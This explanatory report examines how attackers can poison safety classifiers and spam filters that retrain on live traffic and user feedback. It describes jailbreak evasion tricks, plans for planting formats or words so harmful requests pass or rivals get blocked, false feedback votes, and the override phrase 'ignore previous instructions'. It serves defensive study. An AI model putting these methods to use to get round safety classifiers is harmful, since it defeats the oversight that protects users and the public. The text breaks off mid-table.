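# Poisoning of safety classifiers that retrain on their own deployment traffic

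## What a safety classifier is and why it is retrained on its own traffic

A safety classifier is a model that reads a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and decides whether to flag or block it. It is separate from the main model, which writes the answers, and is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants add classifiers because the main model's training to refuse harmful requests can fail. A user who finds the right wording, known as a jailbreak, gets an answer the developer meant to withhold.

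Attackers keep finding new wordings, so developers have to keep updating their classifiers. An obvious source of training data is deployment traffic, meaning the requests, answers and user feedback that a system handles once it is in use. But attackers write some of that traffic, and if they know the next classifier will be trained on it, they can send messages meant to spoil that classifier. Security researchers call this poisoning, which means placing data in a training set to change what the trained model does.

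An input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the main model is still producing it, and can cut it off midway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a system that uses one of each. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% worked on Claude alone and 4.4% worked on Claude with the classifiers.

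The input classifier and the output classifier can each miss attacks because they work separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, so that the input looked like ordinary code. Others told the model to answer in riddles, or to refer to chemicals as food flavorings, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the question. An exchange classifier addresses this by reading the answer together with the request. Testers posing as attackers found 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair, or about half as many per attempt.

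Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the later designs work in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges (about a tenth of the total in one version) to a stronger one. This helps a poisoner, because exchanges that the lightweight classifier learns to allow never reach the stronger one.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

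A classifier outputs a score, for instance between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold and flags everything above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent people. Developers can choose the threshold based on how many refusals they will tolerate. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A developer may accept many more refusals on dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to be surer of catching similar harmful ones.

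Suppose a million requests arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. With invented but not outlandish numbers, the day might look like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Although the false positive rate is low, more than half of the 1,899 flags fall on harmless requests, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If a team used the day's flags as examples of harm in the next round of training, most of those examples would be harmless.

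Real providers cannot fill in this table because nobody knows the true label of every message, but they can count flags. In a trial on live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of it. The comparable figure for the 2025 system was 0.38%, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic noted that the difference from an unguarded Claude was not statistically significant. A flag rate includes both correct blocks and false alarms, so it shows only the highest the false alarm rate could be. Missed attacks are even harder to count because they look the same in the logs as everything else that got through.

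### The retraining loop

Most machine learning methods assume that the data a model meets in use will resemble the data it learned from. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that an attacker can easily break this assumption. It also fails without an attacker, as people bring up new subjects and use new slang. This change in traffic over time is called drift, and it makes an older classifier less accurate. Researchers have measured its effect on a jailbreak detector that is not updated. Retraining helps. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a classifier trained on machine-made variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

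The retraining loop starts with collecting traffic, the step where outsiders have the most influence. Anyone with an account can write requests and use them to steer the answers. An attacker can also choose how many messages to send, how many accounts to use, and when to press the feedback button. Developers add material from other sources, such as jailbreaks that testers report for a reward (a bug bounty) or that hired firms find on public forums.

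Each collected item then needs a label, harmful or harmless. The label may come from an employee or contractor, a language model, the user who reported the item, or an earlier version of the classifier. How much an attacker can do depends heavily on the source of the labels. Barreno and colleagues observe that careful hand labelling sometimes prevents the attacker from choosing the label, though the attacker still chooses the text. If user reports count as labels, the attacker can supply both. If the old classifier does the labelling, the new one learns its mistakes, so an attacker who knows those mistakes has some control over the labels too.

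The developer's staff control training, including how far back the data goes and how much weight live traffic gets relative to older or synthetic examples. An attacker can influence this step only through the data. However, the attacker may end up with more examples in the training set than they submitted if the staff use synthetic expansion, in which a language model turns one observed attack into several training examples.

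The staff choose the test examples and the pass mark. If the examples are fixed and secret, outsiders have little opportunity to influence the test. If they are instead a fresh sample of the traffic used for retraining, attackers have written some of them. Some testers, such as bug bounty participants and government evaluators, are outsiders.

Finally, a person or a script checks the results and releases the new version. The loop then begins again, because attackers can probe the new version and users can complain about it. Anthropic says that in a quick update of this kind, creating the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it takes one to two hours, and deploying it can take days more. Most of this time comes after training, so a developer in a hurry can save the most by shortening evaluation and deployment, the steps that would reveal a poisoned update.

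### Who starts an update

Developers can run this loop in three ways. The first is continuous automatic updating, in which the classifier changes after every message or small batch without human review. Attackers can watch the effect of what they send and adjust within hours. The second is periodic automatic retraining, in which a scheduled job gathers the latest traffic, say every week, trains a new version and releases it if it passes the tests. Attackers then have to send their messages before a cut-off and hold back the real attack until the new version is running. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes periodic retraining as typical of spam filters, virus detectors and network intrusion detectors, and as something patient adversaries can exploit.

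In the remaining design, people start the update and approve it. They notice a problem, decide what data would fix it and look at the results before release. This is slower, but an attacker has to mislead the people as well as the training algorithm. This design can overlap with the automatic ones. For example, software may pick and label every training example, and an engineer may then approve the release after looking only at test scores, without seeing the data.

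### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

People started all the updates that Anthropic has described in detail. For example, in June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which was then newly released. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old safeguards and the new. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

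A second update, by contrast, made the classifier less restrictive. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and rerouted to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the update, which took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution" (the written rules on what to allow and block) and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In the company's tests, the number of rerouted biology requests fell by about 85%.

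For the 2025 classifiers, a language model generated examples from written rules and a contractor supplied a fixed set of harmless queries, so an attacker could not add to either by chatting with Claude. Live traffic could still enter the training data in other ways. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes plans to refine the classifiers with user feedback on false positives and to improve them with jailbreaks found by monitoring. Anthropic's help page on personal data says that it may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, and its notice on model training lists flagged conversations and submitted feedback among its data. These documents allow for such training but do not establish that any given classifier learned from a user's chat.

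Anthropic's February 2026 risk report points to a narrower channel. By then the company had given less priority to monitoring traffic after the fact because it found the results not "actionable enough". It could, however, train on the attempts of approved bug bounty hunters. More than 100 of them were active in an average month, and they sign a confidentiality agreement and can earn up to $45,000 for a jailbreak. An attacker who used that program for poisoning would have to act under a known account, and either pass up the reward or collect it and also do harm.

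Anthropic updates its classifiers frequently. Its safety roadmap mentions three generations of production classifiers in bug bounties on biological weapons between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The February risk report says that a dedicated bug bounty "in general" precedes "significant changes". In these documents, Anthropic does not disclose how much of a classifier's training data comes from live traffic, who or what labels that data, or whether smaller changes can go out without a person's approval. There is therefore good evidence of human control over the large, announced updates, but little for the rest.

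OpenAI describes a similar response to reports. In a document on its 2026 model GPT-5.6, it writes of reported jailbreaks that "we reproduce, mitigate and retest for them", and in an August 2026 update it adds that it monitors performance after launch and adjusts its safeguards as appropriate. Mitigating a jailbreak could mean retraining a classifier, moving a threshold or something else, and it isn't clear from either statement how much of the work is automatic. Google, Meta and Microsoft may do things differently.

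### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's aims

Evasion means writing an input that an existing classifier misjudges, without changing the classifier. The riddles and scattered code above were examples. In a retraining loop, one message can both evade the current classifier and poison the next one. A jailbreak that gets through helps the defender if a reviewer later labels it correctly. But if the classifier it fooled also supplies its training label, it enters the training set as "harmless" and pushes the next version towards accepting similar messages, even if the attacker didn't intend that.

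Barreno and colleagues sort attacks into eight classes, using two options on each of three axes. The first axis is influence. A causative attack works through the training data, while an exploratory attack only exploits errors that the classifier already makes. The second is the kind of failure, since integrity attacks aim for false negatives and availability attacks aim for false positives. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeting one particular item to attacking a broad class indiscriminately.

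Suppose an attacker wants to get one malicious request past a classifier that guards a coding assistant against requests for malware. The attacker spends some weeks sending innocent programming questions in the same odd format and vocabulary, hoping that the next version of the classifier will learn to treat the format as a sign of innocence. This is a targeted causative integrity attack. If any of a hundred malicious requests would do, the attack is closer to indiscriminate, and it is easier because only one has to get through. In Barreno and colleagues' original example, a spammer sends harmless emails containing the words of a coming advertisement in a different order. The main limitation of both attacks is that the classifier has to retrain on the harmless messages before the attacker sends the malicious request or the advertisement.

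A causative availability attack instead makes the retrained classifier block legitimate requests. An attacker could send plainly malicious requests padded with the names of a competitor's software library, so that the classifier learns to block the competitor's customers. Padding the requests with everyday programming terms would spread the damage to everyone. Exploratory attacks don't alter training. An ordinary jailbreak is an exploratory integrity attack, targeted if it extracts one answer and closer to indiscriminate if it gets answers across a whole subject. In an exploratory availability attack, someone could plant alarming text in a web page so that the classifier interrupts any assistant that reads the page for a user.

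Missed attacks hurt a provider, sometimes out of proportion to the harm done. After the Amazon report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for nearly three weeks, although it found in its own tests that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Barreno and colleagues add that failures can be more dangerous when users do not notice them.

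False alarms annoy customers, and they can also lead people to disable or relax the filter. Huang and colleagues argue that an email user whose spam filter keeps blocking legitimate messages is likely to disable it, and will then see the spammer's advertisements. AI providers face the same pressure. Anthropic judged that its first prototype, which resisted thousands of hours of attacks, might not be practical to deploy, partly because it refused too many harmless queries. It now exempts vetted customers from the classifiers where they have a legitimate need, and one life sciences company can use up to 10,000 such exemptions. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards create friction for harmless users and promises to keep reducing it. The relaxation of Fable 5's biology filter, which Anthropic had foreseen at launch, was also a response to false alarms and involved no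 attacker.

An attacker who can cause false alarms adds to this pressure, and the attack may work even if nobody gives in to it. Suppose a provider resets its threshold after each update so that refusals stay at 0.1% of recent traffic. If poisoning raises the scores of harmless messages, the threshold rises too, and harmful requests whose scores have not risen as much can pass below it.

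## Correctly labelled messages that teach a filter to block the wrong things

An attacker can make a classifier give harmless messages higher scores by sending spam that contains ordinary words, even if all of it is correctly labelled. If enough spam mentions invoices, a filter that retrains on it will start to count "invoice" as a sign of spam, and some people will stop receiving their invoices. False labels also help attackers, and spammers have supplied them, for instance by reporting their own mail to Gmail as "not spam".

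In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that correctly labelled spam could teach SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, to block legitimate email. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, say every week, on all the mail its staff receive. Their attacker could write the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and every attack email entered the training set labelled as spam. Labelling by hand would not have kept these emails out or changed their labels, because they were spam.

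### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 (seen only in legitimate mail) and 1 (seen only in spam). Let S and H be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and let S(w) and H(w) be the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score is

P(w) = (S(w)/S) / (S(w)/S + H(w)/H)

A word that appears in 2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail therefore scores 0.5, which is neutral.

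Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and the name of a small supplier appears in 10 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 spam emails that contain the name. It now appears in 101 of 5,101 spam emails, or 1.98%, compared with 0.2% of legitimate ones, so its score is 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.2), or about 0.91. The same 101 emails do much less to a word that was already common in legitimate mail:

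| Legitimate emails containing the word (of 5,000) | Score before | Score after 101 attack emails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.17 |

Rare words are the easiest to poison because the filter has little evidence about them. Ten emails are enough to make the supplier's name look like a sure sign of legitimate mail, and 101 emails are enough to reverse that. SpamBayes also relies heavily on such words because it judges a new email on at most 150 tokens, choosing those with the most extreme scores and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. The name of a colleague or a project often has an extreme score, while a word like "today" has little influence because it appears in all kinds of mail.

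SpamBayes has some protection against thin evidence. It pulls each raw score towards a starting guess x, using the formula

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

where N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word and s is the weight of the guess. This helps when a word has appeared in one odd email. It hardly helps here, because the attack emails count as evidence too. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the supplier's name still goes from 0.05 to 0.90.

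The filter then combines the token scores into one score for the email, using a statistical test. By default, it labels an email legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between. A legitimate email with ten informative words, all as rare as the supplier's name, scores almost 0 before the attack. If the attack emails contained five of those words, it scores 0.40 and becomes unsure; if they contained eight, it scores 0.91 and becomes spam. Nelson and colleagues count "unsure" as nearly as bad for the user as a false alarm, since someone still has to go through those emails.

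### The dictionary and focused attacks

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can include a whole dictionary in every attack email. In SpamBayes, adding one word to an attack does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of an email that contains it, so extra words can only help the attacker. Nelson and colleagues tried this with the 98,568 words of a spell-checker's dictionary and with the 90,000 most frequent words in a sample of posts from Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups.

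The experiment used 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from the TREC 2005 collection of 92,189 emails, which combines real mail from Enron with added spam. The filter was trained with and without attack emails, then tested on emails it had not seen. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spell-checker's dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings common in email. Weekly retraining was only an assumption about how attack emails would get into the training set. The experiment did not follow the filter through repeated rounds of retraining, so it does not show how quickly the damage would build up or fade.

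Nelson and colleagues also tested a filter that resets its thresholds to suit its new scores. They hoped that an attack which raises all scores would still leave spam scoring higher than legitimate mail, so that new thresholds could separate the two. This protected legitimate mail, since the filter never classed it as spam and classed only a moderate amount as unsure. But the filter also classed almost all real spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set.

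A focused attack tries to block one particular email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. After retraining, the spam scores of those words rise sharply, and the scores of words the contractor failed to guess fall slightly. In the experiment, 300 attack emails sent to an inbox of 5,000 changed the classification of 60% of 20 target emails when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each.

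How many attack emails this takes is less clear. The 2008 paper reports a misclassification rate of 32% with half of the words guessed and 100 attack emails. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a thesis by one of the team, reports nearly 100% for what looks like the same setting. The thesis averages over 200 runs instead of 20. Barreno also made sure that the attack emails' headers matched their contents, and mismatched headers may have kept the filter from reading some of the earlier attack emails properly. The higher figure may therefore be closer to the truth, but either rate would be a serious problem for the person waiting for the bid.

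All of these attacks cause false alarms. Nelson and colleagues expected that an attacker could do more by also getting emails labelled as legitimate into the training set. *Misleading learners*, a later chapter (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009), demonstrated an attack that delivers spam to the inbox.

### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

Spammers had been adding innocent words to their mail for years before this study, and people who built filters disagreed about whether it worked. They called the supposed damage "Bayesian poisoning", because filters like SpamBayes use Bayes' rule of probability. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions seemed to depend on what people were selling. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect.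 So did the programmer Paul Graham, who had made Bayesian filters popular. His *So Far, So Good* (2003) reported that the spammers' tricks were not working and that his own filter still had a filtering rate of over 99.7%.

Much of the evidence in this dispute was about evasion rather than poisoning. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) made 1,000 copies of a short spam email that SpamBayes recognised and added 100 random common English words to each. SpamBayes passed 943 as legitimate. CRM114, another filter, passed none. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, posted to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Meyer (2004) objected that the test email had almost no headers and that the training mail seemed to come from a mixture of sources. When Meyer reran the test with public mail, hundreds of the padded emails still got through. With his own mail, the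 filter classified none as legitimate, although it was unsure about many.

That difference fits an argument Graham made in 2002. To outweigh the words that give spam away, a spammer needs words that are especially common in one person's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work, and a stranger cannot know them. The programmer Skip Montanaro disagreed in a message quoted in *spam classification breaker* (Graham-Cumming, 2004), pointing out that a spammer could collect suitable words from a person's web pages and public posts while harvesting email addresses. A focused attack needs the same kind of information, and a business rival would have plenty of it.

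The developers also came close to describing the poisoning attack, but saw its effect as a reason not to worry. Pitt (2004), in the same mailing-list thread as Meyer, expected that if spammers kept adding common words, continued training would soon make those words "neutral or even spammy". Epler (2004) checked 100 common English words in his own filter and found that some already counted strongly towards spam. Such a shift would stop the evasion trick from working, but it would also make legitimate mail containing those words look more like spam. Wittel and Wu had listed the effect of such retraining on false alarms as something to study.

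Stern, Mason and Shepherd had tested it a few months earlier in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). They used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, and added 100 words, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English words, to the body of every spam email. The filter's precision (the share of flagged mail that really is spam) fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. In a version that ignored uninformative words, it fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. The first pair of figures implies that the number of legitimate emails wrongly blocked rose from roughly 90 to 235. The filter also caught slightly more spam.

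Stern and colleagues did not expect spammers to try this attack. All the big spammers would have to take part, and each would do better by staying out, because the others' poisoned mail makes every padded message easier to catch. Filters already in use had also learned from plenty of clean mail, which would slow the damage.

Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He had tried his own method of making a filter miss spam, again with correct labels. He sent the filter large numbers of spam emails with real spam headers and a body of one random eight-letter word. These emails increased the total amount of spam without containing any of the usual spam words, so the share of spam containing those words fell, which lowered the words' scores. It took 341,700 of these emails to get 101 spam emails delivered.

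Five months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, attacked POPFile, another Bayesian filter, with only three spam emails. One repeated "thanks" 1,000 times, and the other two did the same with "next" and "end". POPFile let all three through. The user then correctly marked them as spam, as POPFile encourages users to do, and this made the filter block a short, friendly legitimate email that contained the three words. The attack works because POPFile counts every repetition of a word, whereas SpamBayes counts only the number of emails that contain it. Limiting how much one email can add to a word's total would defeat the attack.

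The 2008 dictionary attack removed one of Stern and colleagues' reasons for doubt, since a single sender could now do the damage with 1% of the emails by making those emails extremely long. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the training set, the attack contained between six and seven times as many tokens as all the clean mail combined. Nelson and colleagues reported this, but argued that the number of emails is more visible than their length. That is fair for an ordinary user, but software can easily check length.

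In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Stern's co-author Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each email. With a limit of 500 words, a sender would need 180 emails to cover the 90,000-word Usenet list once, and 18,180 emails to include each word in 101 spam emails, which is more than the whole original training set. So much extra spam would also dilute the effect, and the supplier's name from the earlier example would reach only 0.69 instead of 0.91. The limit does little against the focused attack, which needs only the words of one email.

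Mason also wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his own report, though he thought the paper's proposed defence, Reject On Negative Impact, might still be worth adding. This is good evidence about mass attacks, which someone in his position would probably have noticed. Spammers also have little commercial reason to use them, because they earn money from mail that arrives and this kind of poisoning makes the filter block more mail. A spammer would gain only if the false alarms led people to switch the filter off. Mason's observation is much weaker evidence about focused attacks, because the victim sees some more spam but never learns that a bid is missing. Barreno argues that only the most sophisticated users would realise that a particular spam email might damage their filter.

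### What carries over to language-model classifiers

A safety classifier built on a language model evaluates words in context instead of giving each word a separate score, so "kill" can count differently in a threat than in a question about stopping a computer process. Adding words to an attack message therefore does not automatically help the attacker, because the added words can change how the classifier treats the others. A message of 90,000 unconnected words also looks unlike anything users normally write. A language-model classifier trained on such messages would probably learn to flag long word lists, and might learn little about the individual words. The 36% figure for SpamBayes therefore cannot be used to predict how 1% of attack messages would affect a language-model classifier.

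Even so, language models can rely too much on single words when those words separate the training examples well. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) studied small language models that detect prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. Attackers often write "ignore previous instructions", and some of these detectors had learned to treat "ignore" as a sign of attack wherever it appeared. One of them flagged a user who asked whether to ignore a warning in some code.

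To measure the problem, Li and Liu looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, which is close to how SpamBayes scores a word. They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing such words. None of the four open-source detectors they tested classified more than 60% of the sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3 did much better on these sentences but were not as good at catching attacks. *CAPTURE* (2025) also describes such detectors as often relying on keywords, but it cites Li and Liu for this, so it adds little independent support.

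The word "ignore" was common in attacks because it is useful there, not because an attacker had planted it to cause false alarms, and the detectors had apparently seen too few harmless sentences that used it. An attacker who pads malicious requests with a competitor's name, as described earlier, is trying to create the same imbalance. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made Llama Guard 4 treat a chosen format, subject or company name as a sign of harm, with comparatively few errors elsewhere. This is evidence that a recent safety classifier can learn such associations, although the training examples responsible were harmless texts wrongly labelled unsafe.

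As a remedy, Li and Liu gave their detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as an attack. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and added them to the training data. The equivalent for SpamBayes would be to train it on more legitimate emails that contain a given word. The number of such emails accounts for the difference between the scores of 0.91 and 0.17 in the table above.

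If the parallel holds, a safety classifier that learns from live traffic is easiest to mislead about things that few harmless training examples mention, such as a little-used software library or a language with few speakers. A developer can add harmless examples that mention these things before an attacker targets them. But nobody has a complete list of the subjects, formats and word combinations an attacker might choose, whereas Li and Liu could test every token because the vocabulary is finite.

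## False reports and other user feedback used as labels

The attack emails in the SpamBayes experiments all had correct labels. An attacker has more freedom when users supply the labels. "Not spam" buttons, abuse reports, appeals against blocked requests and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers all let outsiders judge a piece of text, and a developer can use their judgements as training labels.

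### How a click becomes a label

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" in 2007. Gmail combined these clicks with the decisions of its own classifiers to keep statistics on how much spam and how much legitimate mail came from each source, such as an internet address or a domain. It turned the statistics into a reputation score for each sender and classed mail from senders with very low scores as spam straight away. It also relied heavily on the clicks to train a second system, which learned rules for recognising spam. One person's click could therefore affect everyone's mail, and Google (2007) encouraged users to report spam for that reason.

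Many users rarely or never clicked either button, which left the developer with few labels. Users also click only when the filter has made a mistake, so developers have to find examples of its correct decisions some other way. The obvious way is to assume that a message was in the right folder if nobody complained. But if a new kind of spam got past the filter and 10% of recipients reported it, the other 90% of the copies would enter the training set as legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues say that Google used heuristics to limit this problem, but they do not describe them. Legitimate mail in the spam folder was even harder to identify, because many people hardly ever looked there.

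Honest users also disagree about what is spam. One person wants a shop's newsletter and another considers it spam. Yih, McCann and Kolcz call such messages gray mail in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* and note that they make filters harder to train and evaluate. Gray mail also makes false votes harder to detect, since a provider can't treat every disagreement as an attack.

A filter that has to stop a new campaign quickly cannot wait for thousands of reports. Cloudmark, which sells spam filters, describes a service for some 180 million people that aims to classify a message from the first few reports. To keep those few reporters from deciding for every user, the service gives each reporter a reputation based on how often they have agreed with others.

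### What 1,000 accounts can do

Suppose a spammer sends a message to a million people and one recipient in 1,000 reports it as spam, producing 1,000 honest reports. If the spammer controls another 1,000 accounts that received the message and marks it "not spam" from each of them, the vote is tied. With 3,000 accounts, the spammer has three-quarters of the votes. If only one honest recipient in 10,000 reports the message, 100 accounts are enough for a tie.

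Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1%, or one in 1,000, and never to let it reach 0.3%. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* warns that a high rate can lead to more of a sender's messages being classed as spam. For a mailing to a million people, 0.3% is 3,000 reports. A rival who controlled 3,000 addresses on an honest company's mailing list could bring the company to that limit with false reports alone.

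The spammer may not need to match the number of honest reports. Once the filter has put a message in the spam folder, users have no reason to report it, even if they open the folder and see it. Almost all the votes on that message will then be "not spam", and most of them may come from the spammer. This reasoning assumes that every vote counts equally, but a provider can cap each account's contribution or give more weight to reporters with a good record.

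A thousand accounts are not hard to get. Meta (2026) reports finding about 575,000 accounts that were mass-produced in Pakistan and mostly left dormant, probably to let them age before use. In a separate report, Meta estimates that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active users in the last quarter of 2025.

### False "not spam" votes

In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found spammers using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes made the filter mistake spam for legitimate mail, so the spammers' IP addresses could keep sending for longer. Existing detection methods missed these accounts, but a new method that looked for clusters of accounts found 1.1 million that were probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

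Gmail faced the same attack. Drawing on experience defending Google's services, Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this attack "model skewing" because attackers try to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it blocks.

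This is good evidence that attackers try to poison a large working classifier through its feedback button. However, Bursztein does not say how many accounts or reports were involved, how far the filter moved, or how much more spam reached inboxes. The repeated attempts suggest that the spammers thought the method was worth their time, but they may not have been able to tell whether it worked. Bursztein recommends limiting each user's share of the training data and testing new versions of the classifier on a curated set of examples, but does not say which of these measures Gmail had in place that winter.

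Later evidence comes mainly from email warm-up services. These services send a customer's mail to a network of mailboxes, where software opens it, replies to it and moves it out of the spam folder. This is meant to improve the sender's reputation, the score that Gmail's users were already influencing in 2007. Warmy, one such service, advertises a network of over a million mailboxes.

GMass, an email marketing firm that ran one of these services, says Google told it to shut the service down or lose access to the Gmail interface that its software depends on. According to Warmy, GMass closed the service in January 2023, and more than 1.5 million accounts had relied on it. It is unclear how well warm-up works, because the firms that describe its benefits also sell it. Each customer is also trying to improve one sender's standing, which is a smaller aim than changing what the filter counts as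 spam in general.

### Mass reports against legitimate content

False reports can also get legitimate content blocked. In 2021 Meta removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government to get them removed from Facebook. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, writes that the network filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets. The network relied mainly on real people's accounts and duplicates of them, so a search for fake identities would have missed many of the participants. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* reports that the Vietnamese government said the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, a claim the broadcaster calls false.

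Meta did not say how many of the complaints succeeded, or whether any became training labels. A moderator can restore a post that was taken down because of a false complaint, but if the post has also entered a training set as an example of prohibited speech, the next classifier may flag other critics who write in a similar way, including people nobody has reported. Bursztein advises against letting reports lead directly to penalties, and the same caution applies to using them directly as labels.

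### Complaints about a safety classifier

Strangers cannot see a user's private conversation with an AI system, so they cannot report it. An attacker can instead create conversations and report those. Someone who wants a classifier to block a competitor's customers could use many accounts to ask harmless questions about the competitor's software and report every answer as dangerous. The false labels would resemble those in the *Rapid Poison* experiments, although those did not come from user reports.

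Honest feedback about a safety classifier is also more one-sided than feedback about a spam filter. People who receive spam usually didn't want it and may report it, but someone who gets malware instructions past a safety classifier wanted them and won't report the mistake. People whose harmless requests are blocked have good reason to appeal. A provider that relied only on user feedback would therefore hear about many false positives and very few false negatives, so its classifier would tend to become more permissive even without an attacker.

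Honest appeals are probably few, so an attacker can easily outnumber them. In the invented day at the start, the classifier blocked 999 harmless requests and 900 harmful ones. If 1% of the people whose harmless requests were blocked appeal, the provider receives about ten honest appeals. An attacker who appeals ten correct blocks would then submit about half of all appeals. If the provider accepts every appeal, about half of the resulting "harmless" labels will be on harmful requests.

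A person can read twenty appeals a day, and a careful reader would reject most of the false ones. The risk is greater at a large provider that uses software to review appeals, particularly if that software is the classifier that made the original decision or a closely related model.

### Chatbots that learn from conversation

Some systems learn from what users say to them, without a feedback button. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was not a classifier, but people often cite it as a case of poisoning. When Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported that it would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to adapt its replies to individual users.

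Within hours, Tay was posting racist and political abuse. Microsoft suspended the account after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said people had tried to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

Microsoft never disclosed what the vulnerability was, or whether the abuse had changed the model's training. Neowin points out that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and some of the worst tweets came about that way. A program can repeat a sentence without learning from it. Tay also wrote its own offensive replies, but a chatbot can pick up the tone of a conversation without retraining. Tay is therefore weak evidence about poisoning.

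Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, tested the idea under controlled conditions. They took two small chatbots, one built on a language model called BART and the other a version of Facebook's BlenderBot, and had other chatbots play the users, producing 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each. They then retrained each chatbot on a random half of the resulting examples. They trained it to imitate only the users' side of the conversation, because training on its own replies would have reinforced its mistakes. This precaution is sensible, but it means the attacker writes the kind of message the chatbot learns from.

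The attacker was a program that inserted toxic messages into a chosen share of the conversations. In its most advanced version, a chatbot trained on abusive Reddit comments wrote messages to suit the conversation. The table gives the share of replies that were toxic after retraining on these messages:

| Conversations poisoned | BART, harmless message | BART, toxic message | BlenderBot, harmless message | BlenderBot, toxic message |
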